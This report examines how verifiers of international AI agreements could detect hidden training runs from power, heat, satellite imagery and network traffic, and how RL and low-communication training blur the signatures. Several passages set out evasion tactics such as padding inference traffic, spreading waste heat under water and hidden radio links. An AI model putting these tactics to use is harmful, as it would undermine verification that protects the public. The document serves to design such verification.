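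Temperature responds faster close to the chip, and Rahman and Tajdari's classifier uses it. But the classifier looks for repetition over time only in power, memory use and utilisation, and its accuracy does not show that temperature alone could separate training from inference. The operator's software could not tamper with a thermal camera beside the rack. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* lists such a camera as a possible sensor but leaves heat to future research.

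### Estimating power from cooling equipment

A verifier without access to the site can look at the equipment that removes the heat. Cooling towers have large fans that are visible in satellite photographs. Air-cooled chillers are smaller boxes with many small fans.

The research organisation Epoch AI estimates a site's power by counting this equipment and applying typical performance figures. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* reports that Epoch AI's estimates for Colossus, a large data centre in Memphis, ranged from about 200 to 500 megawatts. The published expected capacity was 300 megawatts. For a second site nearby, Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* also uses company statements and drone pictures, and estimates that the computing equipment can use 946 megawatts.

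These figures describe how much heat a site can remove, not how much it produces. A photograph shows the fans but not their speed, so a busy site and an idle one can look the same. An estimate of 200 to 500 megawatts also leaves the site's computing capacity uncertain by a factor of 2.5, and any uncertainty about the energy per operation adds to that.

Large data centres are easier to detect than small ones. At 10 megawatts, a row of cooling towers looks out of place next to a building of only about 2,000 square metres. At 1 megawatt, a data centre can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels. A site with 100 H100s fits in a 12-metre shipping container, and its cooling units resemble ordinary commercial air conditioning. *How to Catch a GPU* cites a program that searches satellite images for data centres. In tests, the program recognised every site above 10 megawatts and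 missed every site below that size.

### Thermal images from orbit

An infrared camera can show whether a data centre's cooling equipment is running. In December 2025, SatVu, a British company that operates thermal satellites, published an image of a bitcoin-mining data centre in Rockdale, Texas (SatVu, 2025). At a resolution of 3.5 metres, it shows which chillers, transformers and electrical yards were warm and which parts of the site were inactive. The image was probably about two years old when it was published, because the satellite that took it failed in December 2023, according to *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*.

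SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) also says that such images can show investors when a new data centre starts work, sometimes weeks before any announcement. The images would also help a verifier find an undeclared site or check a claim that a site was switched off. But SatVu gives no power estimate for Rockdale that could be compared with a meter reading. The computers there were mining bitcoin, and nothing in SatVu's description of their heat would distinguish them from AI chips.

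None of the thermal measurements described here, including SatVu's image, has distinguished training from inference. The Federation of American Scientists leaves thermal imaging of working data centres to future research. SatVu's replacement satellite, launched in March 2026, has the same resolution, which is fine enough to compare parts of a site but not to show individual racks under a roof.

### Warmer ground around data centres

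In *The data heat island effect*, Marinoni, Lio' and colleagues (2026) looked for a much broader effect by combining satellite measurements of ground temperature from 2004 to 2024 with the locations of data centres outside dense cities. After a data centre opened, the ground there was on average 2.07 °C warmer than in the five years before. The increase ranged from 0.3 to 9.1 °C, and an average increase of 1 °C extended up to 4.5 kilometres from the site.

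Others doubt that computing caused this warming. In Futurism's *Hot Commodity*, Chris Preist of the University of Bristol asks how much of it comes from the computers and how much from the building, which sunlight also heats. The writer Andy Masley argues that the building's surface almost certainly explains all of it, and that any large building would have the same effect.

A rough calculation supports the doubts about distance. If a 100-megawatt data centre spread its heat evenly over a circle with a radius of 4.5 kilometres, each square metre would receive about 1.6 watts. That is around 1% of the average sunlight reaching the ground, which seems too little to warm the ground by 1 °C. However, Marinoni and colleagues found that the temperature rose when the data centres began operating, whereas a new roof would start to affect the temperature during construction. This timing is evidence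 for waste heat only if the opening dates in their data are accurate.

Even if the waste heat is real, these measurements would be of little use for monitoring computation, because they are monthly averages on a grid of 500-metre squares and cannot show what a data centre did on a particular day.

### Spreading the heat out

An operator cannot get rid of the total heat but can spread it out until the temperature rise is too small to notice. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) calculated how this would work for a secret data centre on the seabed. They assumed 100,000 H100s or their equivalent, which would give off 150 to 200 megawatts of heat.

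When a current carries the heat away, the water warms by about

temperature rise = heat per second / (heat capacity × current speed × width × depth)

where the heat capacity is per cubic metre of water, the width is that of the data centre across the current, and the depth is that of the layer of water that mixes with the heat. For 200 megawatts, a width of 100 metres and a mixed layer of 10 metres, a current of 0.17 metres a second keeps the rise to 0.3 °C. Coastal currents are usually faster than that, and the sea's surface temperature naturally varies by 0.3 to 0.5 °C even in relatively stable waters.

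Satellites have tracked warm water up to 100 kilometres from a South Korean nuclear power station that has a capacity of about 5,900 megawatts and discharges the water at a single point on the surface. The underwater data centre would release far less heat, about 35 metres down and spread over 1.7 to 9 hectares.

In calm water the heat would be easier to detect. With a current of 0.005 metres a second, 150 megawatts spread over a width of 300 metres would warm the water by 0.7 °C if the heat mixed through all 35 metres of depth, and by 2.4 °C if it stayed in a 10-metre layer. An operator would therefore avoid lakes and sheltered bays, although secret construction might be easier there. Teague and colleagues think monitors would be more likely to notice the ships that lay the cables and service the site than to notice the warm water. They also think an ordinary-looking industrial building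 on land would be a much easier hiding place.

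## Network traffic between chips

The data that chips send one another is part of the computation, unlike power and heat, which are by-products. A large training run uses many copies of the model, each held by its own group of chips, and the groups have to exchange data to combine the copies' updates. Groups that answer users' questions can work separately, so a verifier might recognise training by the amount of data that passes between groups.

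### What training sends

Suppose a model has 70 billion weights. In each training step, every copy of the model computes one gradient value per weight. At 2 bytes per value, each copy has 140 GB of gradients to combine with those of the other copies.

The copies often do this in a ring. Each of the N copies cuts its gradient into N pieces. On the first lap, every copy passes a piece to its neighbour, which adds its own values and passes the sum on. On the second lap, the finished sums travel round until every copy has all of them. Each lap takes N − 1 transfers, so each copy sends

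data sent per step = 2 × (N − 1)/N × size of the gradient

Each copy sends 245 GB per step with 8 copies and 277 GB with 100. The amount approaches 280 GB as the ring grows.

Inference needs far less network traffic between chips than training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* compares the two using published figures for Llama 3.1, a Meta model with 405 billion weights. Meta trained it mostly in groups of 128 Nvidia H100 chips, and each training step took 6.2 seconds. If each group sends its gradient to a central server once per step and gets the average back, the group needs 131 GB/s in each direction. Passing gradients around a ring of groups instead would need nearly twice as much.

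A group of the same size doing inference could process about 40,000 prompt tokens a second. Seventeen bits are enough to identify any token in the model's vocabulary, so the group would receive about 85 KB/s of prompts and send about 17 KB/s of answers. Training therefore needs about 1.5 million times as much bandwidth between groups as inference does.

This gap exists only between groups of chips. Within a group, the chips split one copy of the model and exchange intermediate results during both training and inference. Some inference also sends a lot of data between groups. Loading a 70-billion-weight model moves the same 140 GB as sending one gradient, and an operator who processes prompts on some servers and generates answers on others must transfer intermediate results that are much larger than tokens.

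### How to train with less traffic

An operator can reduce training traffic by exchanging less often or by sending less each time.

One way to reduce this traffic is to add up the gradients from several batches before exchanging them. With four batches per exchange, average traffic falls from 280 GB to 70 GB per batch. But the weights then change only a quarter as often, and the larger effective batch has the same diminishing returns that make uneven batches inefficient.

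Another way to reduce traffic is to round the numbers being sent. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a model with 2 billion weights. Sending 4 bits per value instead of 16 raised the loss by only 0.09%. Sending 2 bits raised it by 32%, and 1 bit by 83%.

A third way is to let the copies drift apart for a while. Google DeepMind's DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training, works like this:

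1. All copies start from the same weights. Each trains alone for H steps and updates its own weights at every step.
2. Each copy subtracts its new weights from the shared starting weights.
3. The copies average these differences, use the average to change the shared weights, and start again from the result.

If a shared weight is 0.50 and two copies move it to 0.46 and 0.48, the differences are 0.04 and 0.02. In the simplest version, the shared weight falls by their average, 0.03, to 0.47.

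With H = 100, the copies of the 70-billion-weight model still send 280 GB at each exchange, but the average falls 100-fold to 2.8 GB per step. Rounding to 4 bits would cut the average to 0.7 GB. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, also removes the large bursts by exchanging different parts of the model at different times.

A larger H makes training less effective. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) explains that the copies diverge further, so their average becomes a poorer guide to how the weights should change. In early experiments that Scher and Thiergart review, a model with 150 million weights learned about as well with 500 steps between exchanges as with ordinary training. A model with 1.1 billion weights was slightly worse with 125 steps and worse still with 500.

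The pattern of the exchange can change too. In *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026), the copies mix their weights only approximately, so they don't all end up with identical weights, and the model learns about as well as with DiLoCo. The system in *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (2026) exchanges at fixed intervals, for example every ten minutes, and sends only the changes since the last shared version. It uses a single outgoing connection, so it works behind firewalls that block incoming ones.

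### Training over long distances

Decoupled DiLoCo divides the model into 24 parts and exchanges one part at each step. The exchange runs in the background, so no copy of the model has to wait for the others. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, Rush et al., 2026) reports simulations of training across eight data centres, in which ordinary training needed 198 gigabits per second (Gb/s) of bandwidth and the new method needed 0.84 Gb/s, about 236 times less. These figures are for a model with 5 billion weights, one-second steps and chips that compute 95% of the time.

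Douillard and colleagues also trained a model with 12 billion weights across four regions of the United States, over links of 2 to 5 Gb/s. This was more than 20 times faster than ordinary training over the same links. They call the comparison somewhat contrived, because anyone planning a large ordinary run would reserve more bandwidth.

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes training a larger model, with 72 billion weights, on 1.1 trillion tokens over the public internet. Up to 20 participants contributed at a time, each with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips. Each participant trained separately for 30 steps, which took 20 minutes, and then exchanged results with the others for about 70 seconds. *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025) reports an average of 12 seconds per exchange for an 8-billion-weight model trained with the same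 method.

In the method, SparseLoCo, each participant sends only the 64 largest changes from every block of 4,096, using 2 bits for each value and 12 bits for its position. The participant keeps what it did not send and adds 95% of that to the next round's changes. This may be why 2-bit values work here when they failed for Decoupled DiLoCo.

Lidin and colleagues report 146-fold compression relative to 4-byte values, which is 73-fold relative to 2-byte gradients, so each message is about 2 GB instead of 144 GB. Exchanging messages only every 30 steps brings the total saving to about 2,200-fold.

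The bandwidth figures are harder to reconcile. Each participant downloads the messages of up to 19 others, or about 37 GB. Doing that in 70 seconds takes more than 4 gigabits per second, about eight times the stated limit of 500 megabits per second, so the limit may have been in megabytes.

| Training run | Weights | Exchange between groups | Traffic | Quality compared with ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
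| Decoupled DiLoCo | 5 billion | 1/24 of the weights each step | 0.84 instead of 198 Gb/s (simulated) | 64.1% against 64.4% average accuracy |
| Decoupled DiLoCo | 9 billion | 1/24 of the weights each step | not given | Text: 68.0% against 67.8%. Images: 55.3% against 56.2% |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, four regions | 12 billion | in the background | links of 2 to 5 Gb/s | not given |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | every 30 steps | 2 GB instead of 144 GB per message | no matched comparison |

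Decoupled DiLoCo reduces model quality only slightly. The loss for Covenant-72B is unknown because nobody trained the same model on the same data in the ordinary way. Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B. On a test of common sense, Covenant-72B scored 80.6% and LLaMA-2-70B scored 84.3%. LLaMA-2-70B was trained on different data and nearly twice as many tokens.

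All these methods reduce traffic between groups. Within each Covenant participant's machine, the eight chips still exchanged data at full speed in every step, so what verifiers can detect depends on where they measure.

### Where to tap the network

A network tap is a device that copies the data passing along a connection. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers taps at individual chips and at the level of servers or above. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes taps on every cable that leaves the data centre.

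| Position of the tap | What it can record | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Chip | Data moving between a chip and its memory or neighbouring chips | Terabytes per second, on connections that are hard to modify |
| Server, rack or larger group | Data moving between servers or groups, including their gradient exchanges | About 100 GB/s, with no view of traffic inside a server |
| Boundary of the data centre | Prompts, answers, files and exchanges with other sites | No view of training that stays inside |

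Chip-level taps would reveal the most, but manufacturers keep some chip-level connections proprietary and package the memory with the chip. Baker and colleagues think adding a tap would require redesigning or modifying this hardware. Connections between servers are more modular and have more open specifications.

Even there, the tap could not store all the traffic. At 100 GB/s, a one-terabyte drive fills up in ten seconds, so the tap would have to store random samples or analyse the data as it passes. The samples would include the small programs that tell each chip what to do. The verifier could re-run some of these on trusted chips and check whether the operator's declared code explains the rest. Baker and colleagues call that last check an unsolved problem. Encryption is another obstacle, because the operator would have to either leave the traffic unencrypted or share the keys with chips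 that both sides trust.

At the boundary, the verifier would receive only hashes, short fingerprints that change if the data changes, while the operator would store the data. Later, the verifier would pick some hashes, and the operator would have to send the matching data to a secure facility to be checked against the declared work. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of exposing an operator who misreports 0.1% of the records.

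A boundary tap is meant to detect the results of hidden training leaving the site. The finished weights of a 70-billion-weight model take up 140 GB, so the operator would have to disguise a large transfer or use the model only inside the monitored site. Training spread over several sites would be easier to detect, because every exchange between sites crosses the boundary.

### Recognising training from its traffic

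The 2026 studies of disguised training do not give a detection rate for network traffic alone. Rahman and Tajdari came closest. Their telemetry included the data moving in and out of each chip, but their detector combined this with power, memory use and other readings.

Heim and colleagues judged in 2024 that cloud companies could probably develop ways to recognise training from information they mostly already have. They did not test such methods, and they left open how well the methods would resist evasion.

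Low-communication training makes the task harder. Over a full round, a Covenant participant's uploads average about 12 Mb/s. Cankaya and colleagues note that chat services often send each token of an answer separately, with about 200 bytes of packaging. A 128-chip group writing 8,000 tokens a second this way would send about 13 Mb/s, so the participant's uploads would not stand out by volume. Its downloads average about 240 Mb/s and would stand out more, but the operator could reduce them by having a server combine the messages first.

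Operators can inflate their traffic readings at any time by having chips send meaningless data, but they cannot use this padding to reduce a high reading, because the data that training needs still has to cross the cable. An operator that plans ahead can still hide a training run by padding its inference traffic for months, until heavy traffic is normal at that site, and then replacing the padding with training traffic so that the total doesn't change. A verifier could prevent this by capping the traffic instead of trying to interpret it.

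### Limiting the bandwidth between groups

Scher and Thiergart propose a cap on network traffic between groups of chips. Each group would have, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside the group and very slow ones to other groups. The slow connections could carry prompts and answers, but sending gradients over them would take too long. Because the rule would restrict the computation itself, the verifier would not need a classifier.

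A single group could still train a model, but not a very large one. If 128 H100s run at 40% of their top speed, they perform about 5 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, or 4 × 10²³ in 90 days. Reaching the former US reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations would take them about 60 years.

To choose the limit, Scher and Thiergart allowed for progress in low-communication training by assuming that an evader could exchange gradients 100 times less often and compress them 100-fold. Training a model the size of Llama 3.1 would then require transferring about 8 GB every 620 seconds, or 13 MB/s, in each direction. To make such a run about 100 times slower, they suggested a limit of 125 KB/s (1 Mb/s). This limit is still above the 85 KB/s they estimated for reading prompts.

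They also considered pipeline parallelism, which exchanges no gradients between copies. Each group holds a few layers of one very large model and passes its results for every token to the next group. If the results for each token are 5,000 16-bit numbers, a 1 Mb/s connection can carry the results for 12.5 tokens a second. Even with 100-fold compression, the run would be about 2,000 times slower than Llama's training.

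Such a limit would arguably be hard to spoof, because no program can push more data through a connection than the connection can carry. By contrast, an operator can reprogram chips to imitate the power draw of inference. The verifier can check the connections with inspections and cameras, without seeing the operator's code, weights or data.

An evader would instead have to add a secret connection. A hidden radio link of about 500 Mb/s, as fast as a 5G phone, could be enough for distributed training, so Scher and Thiergart suggest enclosing each group in a metal cage that blocks radio signals. They rate the whole approach highly feasible and think it could be ready in less than two years.

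The limit would also restrict permitted work. Images and video might need too much bandwidth. Text answers would have to leave the group as bare tokens, because the extra data that chat services add would exceed the limit about 13-fold. Loading Llama 3.1 through a 1 Mb/s connection would take 75 days, so the operator would need a switch that restores full speed, perhaps once every 48 hours.

An evader could use those openings to synchronise a hidden run. But at Llama's pace, the copies of the model would train separately for about 28,000 steps between openings, compared with 30 steps between synchronisations for Covenant-72B.

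### Whether distributed training defeats the limit

Scher and Thiergart worried most that better distributed training methods would make their limit too generous. They thought training was unlikely ever to need as little traffic as inference, but they expected that a verifier would have to keep adjusting the limit.

The 2026 results are still within the assumed total saving of 10,000-fold. Covenant-72B achieved about 2,200-fold. Over a 1 Mb/s connection, one of its 2 GB messages would take 4.4 hours to upload. In that time, a participant with eight B200s could do about 400 training steps, and a group of 128 chips could do about 6,300 if speed grows in proportion to the number of chips. Either the chips would have to sit idle, or the copies of the model would have to diverge much more than in any of the runs described here. The group would also need time to download the combined result, and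 a larger model would have larger messages.

A verifier has to hold the connections far below the speed of standard equipment. An ordinary 1 Gb/s network cable can carry the 0.84 Gb/s that Decoupled DiLoCo's simulated 5-billion-weight run needs. Over the same cable, a Covenant participant could upload its message in 16 seconds and download all the others in about five minutes, a tolerable delay after 20 minutes of computing.

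The verifier would also have limited room to tighten the rule later. If new methods cut traffic to a hundredth of what Scher and Thiergart assumed, a hidden training run could proceed at nearly full speed within the 1 Mb/s limit. The verifier could lower the limit by requiring operators to compress their tokens, which Scher and Thiergart think could take less than one bit each instead of 17. Faster chips would require a higher limit, because a group that handles more tokens a second needs more bandwidth for permitted work.

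On present evidence, a strict bandwidth limit would be harder to evade than a classifier that watches traffic. Low-communication training already reduces some training traffic to the volume of ordinary inference, but it cannot yet run over a connection as slow as 1 Mb/s without a large loss of speed or quality. However, a limit requires operators to rebuild their networks and accept inspectors, while the tap a classifier uses can leave the network's speed unchanged.

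The limit would do little to restrict training that consists mostly of inference. Scher and Thiergart point out that a developer might spend most of its computing on generating text for a model to learn from, and separate groups of chips can do that without exchanging gradients.

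## When ordinary training stops looking like training

Faults slip the same way today as they did in 1960, so seismologists can still use recordings from the 1960s to identify new events. But AI developers change their training methods and chips within months, usually to save time or money, and a change can remove a signature even if nobody wants to hide anything. The clearest example is the spread of training that consists mostly of inference.

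### How reinforcement learning divides the work

In pretraining, a model learns to predict existing text. In reinforcement learning (RL), it learns from its own attempts at tasks:

1. **Generation.** The model writes many answers to each task. This is inference.
2. **Scoring.** A program or another model scores the answers, for example by running tests on code.
3. **Update.** The chips run forward and backward passes on the scored answers and change the weights to make good answers more likely.
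4. **Weight transfer.** The chips that generate answers receive the new weights.

Generation is slow because the model writes one token at a time. *RL in the Wild* (2025) explains that memory speed usually limits generation, while arithmetic speed limits the update.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one of the largest RL runs that any developer of open models has made public. The company pretrained Beam, a model with 501 billion weights, on 6,144 Nvidia GB300 chips for 21.9 days. It then used about 10,500 chips for about four weeks of RL. If all of those chips ran the whole time, RL took more than twice as much chip time as pretraining. For every chip that updated the weights, 3.9 to 5.4 chips generated answers, so about 80 to 84% of the chips did inference.

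The share varies between runs. *FlashNext-RL* (2026) covers training for software engineering, while *Qwen-CUA* (2026) and *SCALECUA* (2026) cover models that operate a computer through its screen. *ROSE* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) and *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) measure time instead of chips, in systems where generation and updating take turns.

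| Study | Hardware | Share spent on generation |
|---|---|---|
| Reflection AI | about 10,500 chips | 80–84% of chips |
| *FlashNext-RL* | 4 machines | 75% of machines |
| *Qwen-CUA* | 512 chips | 50% of chips |
| *SCALECUA* | 64 chips | 25% of chips |
| Gao and colleagues | 16 chips | over 70% of time |
| *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* | 16 chips | 49–58% of time |

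The share of chips used for generation can understate its share of the work. *CUA-Gym* (2026) describes a run similar to Qwen-CUA's on the same number of chips, and reports that generation accounted for most of the cost and that the training chips were comparatively idle.

The balance between generation and updating can also shift within a run. *Libra* (2026) describes a run in which the average sequence grew from about 2,500 to 11,500 tokens as the model's way of answering changed. Longer answers slow generation far more than updating. When sequences grew from 1,000 to 32,000 tokens, generation time rose from 30 to 2,850 seconds, but updating time rose only from 135 to 527 seconds. If the two phases took turns, updating would take up 82% of the time with 1,000-token sequences and 16% with 32,000-token sequences. A verifier who recorded the run's signature in its first week might not recognise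 the run later.

### Generating and updating at the same time

When generation and updating take turns, the update cannot start until the last answer is finished. Gao and colleagues found that three-quarters of the answers were complete within 30% of the generation time, which left many chips idle while the remaining answers finished. A power meter would record a cycle lasting minutes, in which power use is irregular during inference, falls as chips run out of work, and then follows the pattern of training.

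Asynchronous RL avoids the wait by running generation and updating at the same time on separate chips. *LlamaRL* (2025) was an early asynchronous design, and Reflection AI used one for Beam about 18 months later. In *Miles v0.1* (2026), the generating chips pause only to install new weights. Reflection AI lets its generating chips install new weights at different times, so they need not all pause at once. A later version of the model may finish an answer that an earlier version started.

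Asynchronous RL removes part of the usual signature of training. Most ways of disguising training slow it down, but asynchronous RL speeds it up, so developers adopt it without intending to hide anything.

### What the detectors would measure

A probe on a generating chip's supply cable will never find an optimizer update, because none takes place there.

Updates may be rare on a training chip. Every five-second training recording that Gargiulo and Kulp used contained a complete update, but the Qwen-CUA run made 1,000 updates in about five days, or one every seven minutes. At that rate, only about 1% of five-second recordings would capture an update, and the detector would have to rely on the forward and backward passes in between. Longer recordings would help if the verifier had chosen a training chip. With Beam's division of labour, ten chips picked at random would include at least one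 training chip 82 to 90% of the time.

Rahman and Tajdari do not list RL among the training runs used for their telemetry classifier. Their closest test was of a disguise that mixed training with 2 to 20 times as much inference on the same chip. A classifier trained only on undisguised work caught 52 to 60% of it, and one trained on other disguises caught 87%. The added inference is wasted computing for an evader, but RL needs inference to produce the data that the model learns from, so an operator who generates and updates on the same chips gets a similar mixture without extra computing.

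Power levels can also lead a verifier to suspect the wrong chips, if the verifier expects training to draw the most power. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) reports that during RL on Olmo 3, an open model, the chips generating answers drew about 600 watts each. The training chips drew only 130 to 220 watts because they were waiting for those answers. In supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns from ready-made examples, chips drew 560 to 660 watts.

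If 80% of a site's chips generated answers at 600 watts each and the other 20% trained at 175 watts each, training would use only 7% of the chips' power. The cadence tracker was tested mainly on sites where one run used 90% of the AI power.

The rhythm of training can remain visible even when only a small share of the chips are training. Suppose 8,500 generating chips each fluctuate independently by 200 watts. Their total typically fluctuates by about 18 kilowatts. If 1,900 training chips swing together by 50 watts each, their total swings by 95 kilowatts, which might well be detectable by a facility meter.

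This requires the training chips' activity to repeat at regular intervals, and an update every seven minutes is far too infrequent for the tracker. A pattern that repeats about once a second would have to come from the smaller batches that the chips process between updates. Answers differ greatly in length, which would make these batches uneven, and uneven batches were the best way to evade the tracker. But Reflection AI packs answers together by length to balance the work, which should make the pattern more regular. The Olmo 3 figures are averages, so we can't tell from them which effect is stronger.

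In an appendix, Kimpson and colleagues simulated an "asynchronous" run whose cadence drifted and slipped heavily, with no other jobs at the site. Three classifiers detected the run in 47%, 59% and 100% of its five-minute recordings. But the simulated run still alternated between computing and synchronising, so the result is weak evidence about how detectable RL with separate groups of chips would be.

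### Training on chips that serve customers

Gao and colleagues generate answers for training on chips that are already serving customers. These chips have spare capacity because companies provide enough of them to handle peak demand. In a replay of one day's real traffic, the chips used only 18.9% of their computing capacity on average. The system gives customers priority and uses the remaining capacity for the training run. This made training 1.3 to 3.3 times as fast as using a fixed set of chips.

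At a site that handles both customer requests and training, the same chip may process one and then the other, doing the same kind of computation for both. A power meter can't distinguish them, however accurate it is.

The weight transfers could still reveal the run. An ordinary server can keep the same weights until the company changes its model, but the chips that generate outputs in an RL run repeatedly need new ones. Beam's weights take up about 1,000 GB, but the transfers can be much smaller. Gao and colleagues found that more than 95% of the weights did not change in an update. By sending only the changes, they kept each transfer within 20 seconds over a 20 Gb/s connection.

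The 1 Mb/s connections that Scher and Thiergart proposed between groups of chips would be too slow for frequent transfers of this kind. If 5% of Beam's weights changed, sending just the new values would take over four days. The limit would hinder RL that is spread across groups, but do little against training on text generated beforehand.

### When inference looks like training

The opposite change, in which inference becomes more regular, would raise false alarms, as it did in Kimpson and colleagues' simulations of pulsed requests.

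Generation for RL could become regular more easily than generation for a chat service, because the operator decides when each task starts. Many RL tasks also have more input than output. In Gao and colleagues' tests, 77% to 86% of the tokens were input, which the model processed in prefill, the phase most like training.

Reflection AI found that prefill on one chip could delay the other chips in its group, so it scheduled prefills in waves across the group. The chips then alternate between shared bursts of heavy arithmetic and lighter decoding. If the waves came at steady intervals and several groups were synchronized, a facility meter might record a rhythm like that of training. An alarm based on that rhythm would be false at a public chat service, and even at a site running RL, where it would correctly indicate training, it would be responding to prefill scheduling.

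Large, regular drops in measured power may be another clue to training. *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026) reports that power fell to a low plateau each time a fine-tuning run saved a copy of the model. During continuous serving, power swung repeatedly between prefill and decode but had no such drops. However, developers can save copies in the background while training continues, as Reflection AI does, which should make the drops smaller.

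### Unfamiliar chips

Rahman and Tajdari checked how well their classifier carries over to new hardware by training it on eight of their nine chip models and testing it on the ninth, with each model left out in turn. It was always right on eight of the nine. On the other, Nvidia's B200, its accuracy was 99.4% according to the paper's text and 99.8% according to its table, a difference too small to affect the conclusion.

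The classifiers needed varied training data. A classifier trained on data from one data-centre chip was consistently more than 90% accurate on other data-centre chips, but classifiers trained on data from a single consumer chip often scored below 50% on data-centre chips, too low to be useful for this purpose.

The nearly perfect scores come from a fairly easy test. The nine chip models include two versions of the A100 and two of the H100, so leaving out one version still left a similar chip in the training data. The classifier had probably also seen many of the same programs running on other chips. The test therefore shows that the classifier can recognise familiar programs on a new Nvidia chip, but not that it can recognise a new training method. Rahman and Tajdari did not test the GB300 chips that trained Beam, or any chips from AMD, Huawei, Google or Amazon.

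A single run can also use several kinds of chip. *AReaL-Hex* (2025) describes asynchronous RL spread over different kinds of GPU, so a verifier might need to recognise generation on one kind and weight updates on another.

Seismologists face a similar difficulty when they apply one region's P/S threshold to another, but a region's rock hardly changes once they have measured it. A verifier of AI training would have to collect new recordings for each new generation of chips. This is manageable, because the verifier can buy or borrow a new chip and run known programs on it. A new training method is harder to prepare for, since its developer may keep it secret.

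### What training has to involve

Every training method must calculate a change from data or feedback and write it into the weights. If several groups of chips hold copies of one model, the changes must eventually reach every copy. Nearly all current methods also use a backward pass, but a developer could instead make small changes to the weights, compare the resulting losses using forward passes alone, and keep the changes that help. For large models, this is usually far less efficient.

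The rest of the familiar signature depends on current engineering. With low-communication training, copies of a model already don't need to exchange gradients at every step. Reflection AI overlaps communication with computation, which shortens the pauses that produce the rhythm in power draw. Its software also makes all training chips clear unused memory together every 50 steps. This could add a slower rhythm, but a small change to the code would remove it. In *Energy-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026), fixing the chips' clock speeds lowered the power draw in every phase of RL with little effect on how long the phases took. A classifier trained on the old power levels might then need retraining.

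Pretraining has changed less. *Singularity-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can build other AI systems, recorded chip activity while one agent worked on six tasks. Pretraining kept all four chips busy more consistently than the agent's other work, while RL used them in short bursts. Beam also had weeks of pretraining before RL began. A detector that recognises only pretraining could therefore still catch developers who build a large model from scratch, but it would miss someone who downloads an open model and improves it with RL.

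### What a rule counts as training

Rahman and Tajdari cite a proposed treaty that would restrict or prohibit training above certain amounts of compute but allow inference. RL does not fit neatly into either category.

If the rule counts only the chips that update weights, it leaves out about four-fifths of the chips in Beam's RL run, even though those chips generated the answers that determined what the model learned. If the rule also counts generation, a chip that only runs inference may be taking part in training. That depends on where its output goes, which can't be determined from power or heat measurements.

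If a rule sets its threshold in arithmetic operations, the gap may be smaller than one would guess from the number of chips. Training on a token takes about three times as much arithmetic as generating it. If the model generates every token once and trains on it once, generation accounts for about a quarter of the operations, even if it occupies most of the chips. Generation's share rises if the developer discards many answers or the model has to reread long conversations.

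A rule could instead cover all computation whose results a developer uses to change a model's weights. This would include generation, but recognising what a single chip is doing would no longer be enough. The verifier would have to follow data from one group of chips to another, using network taps or trustworthy records.
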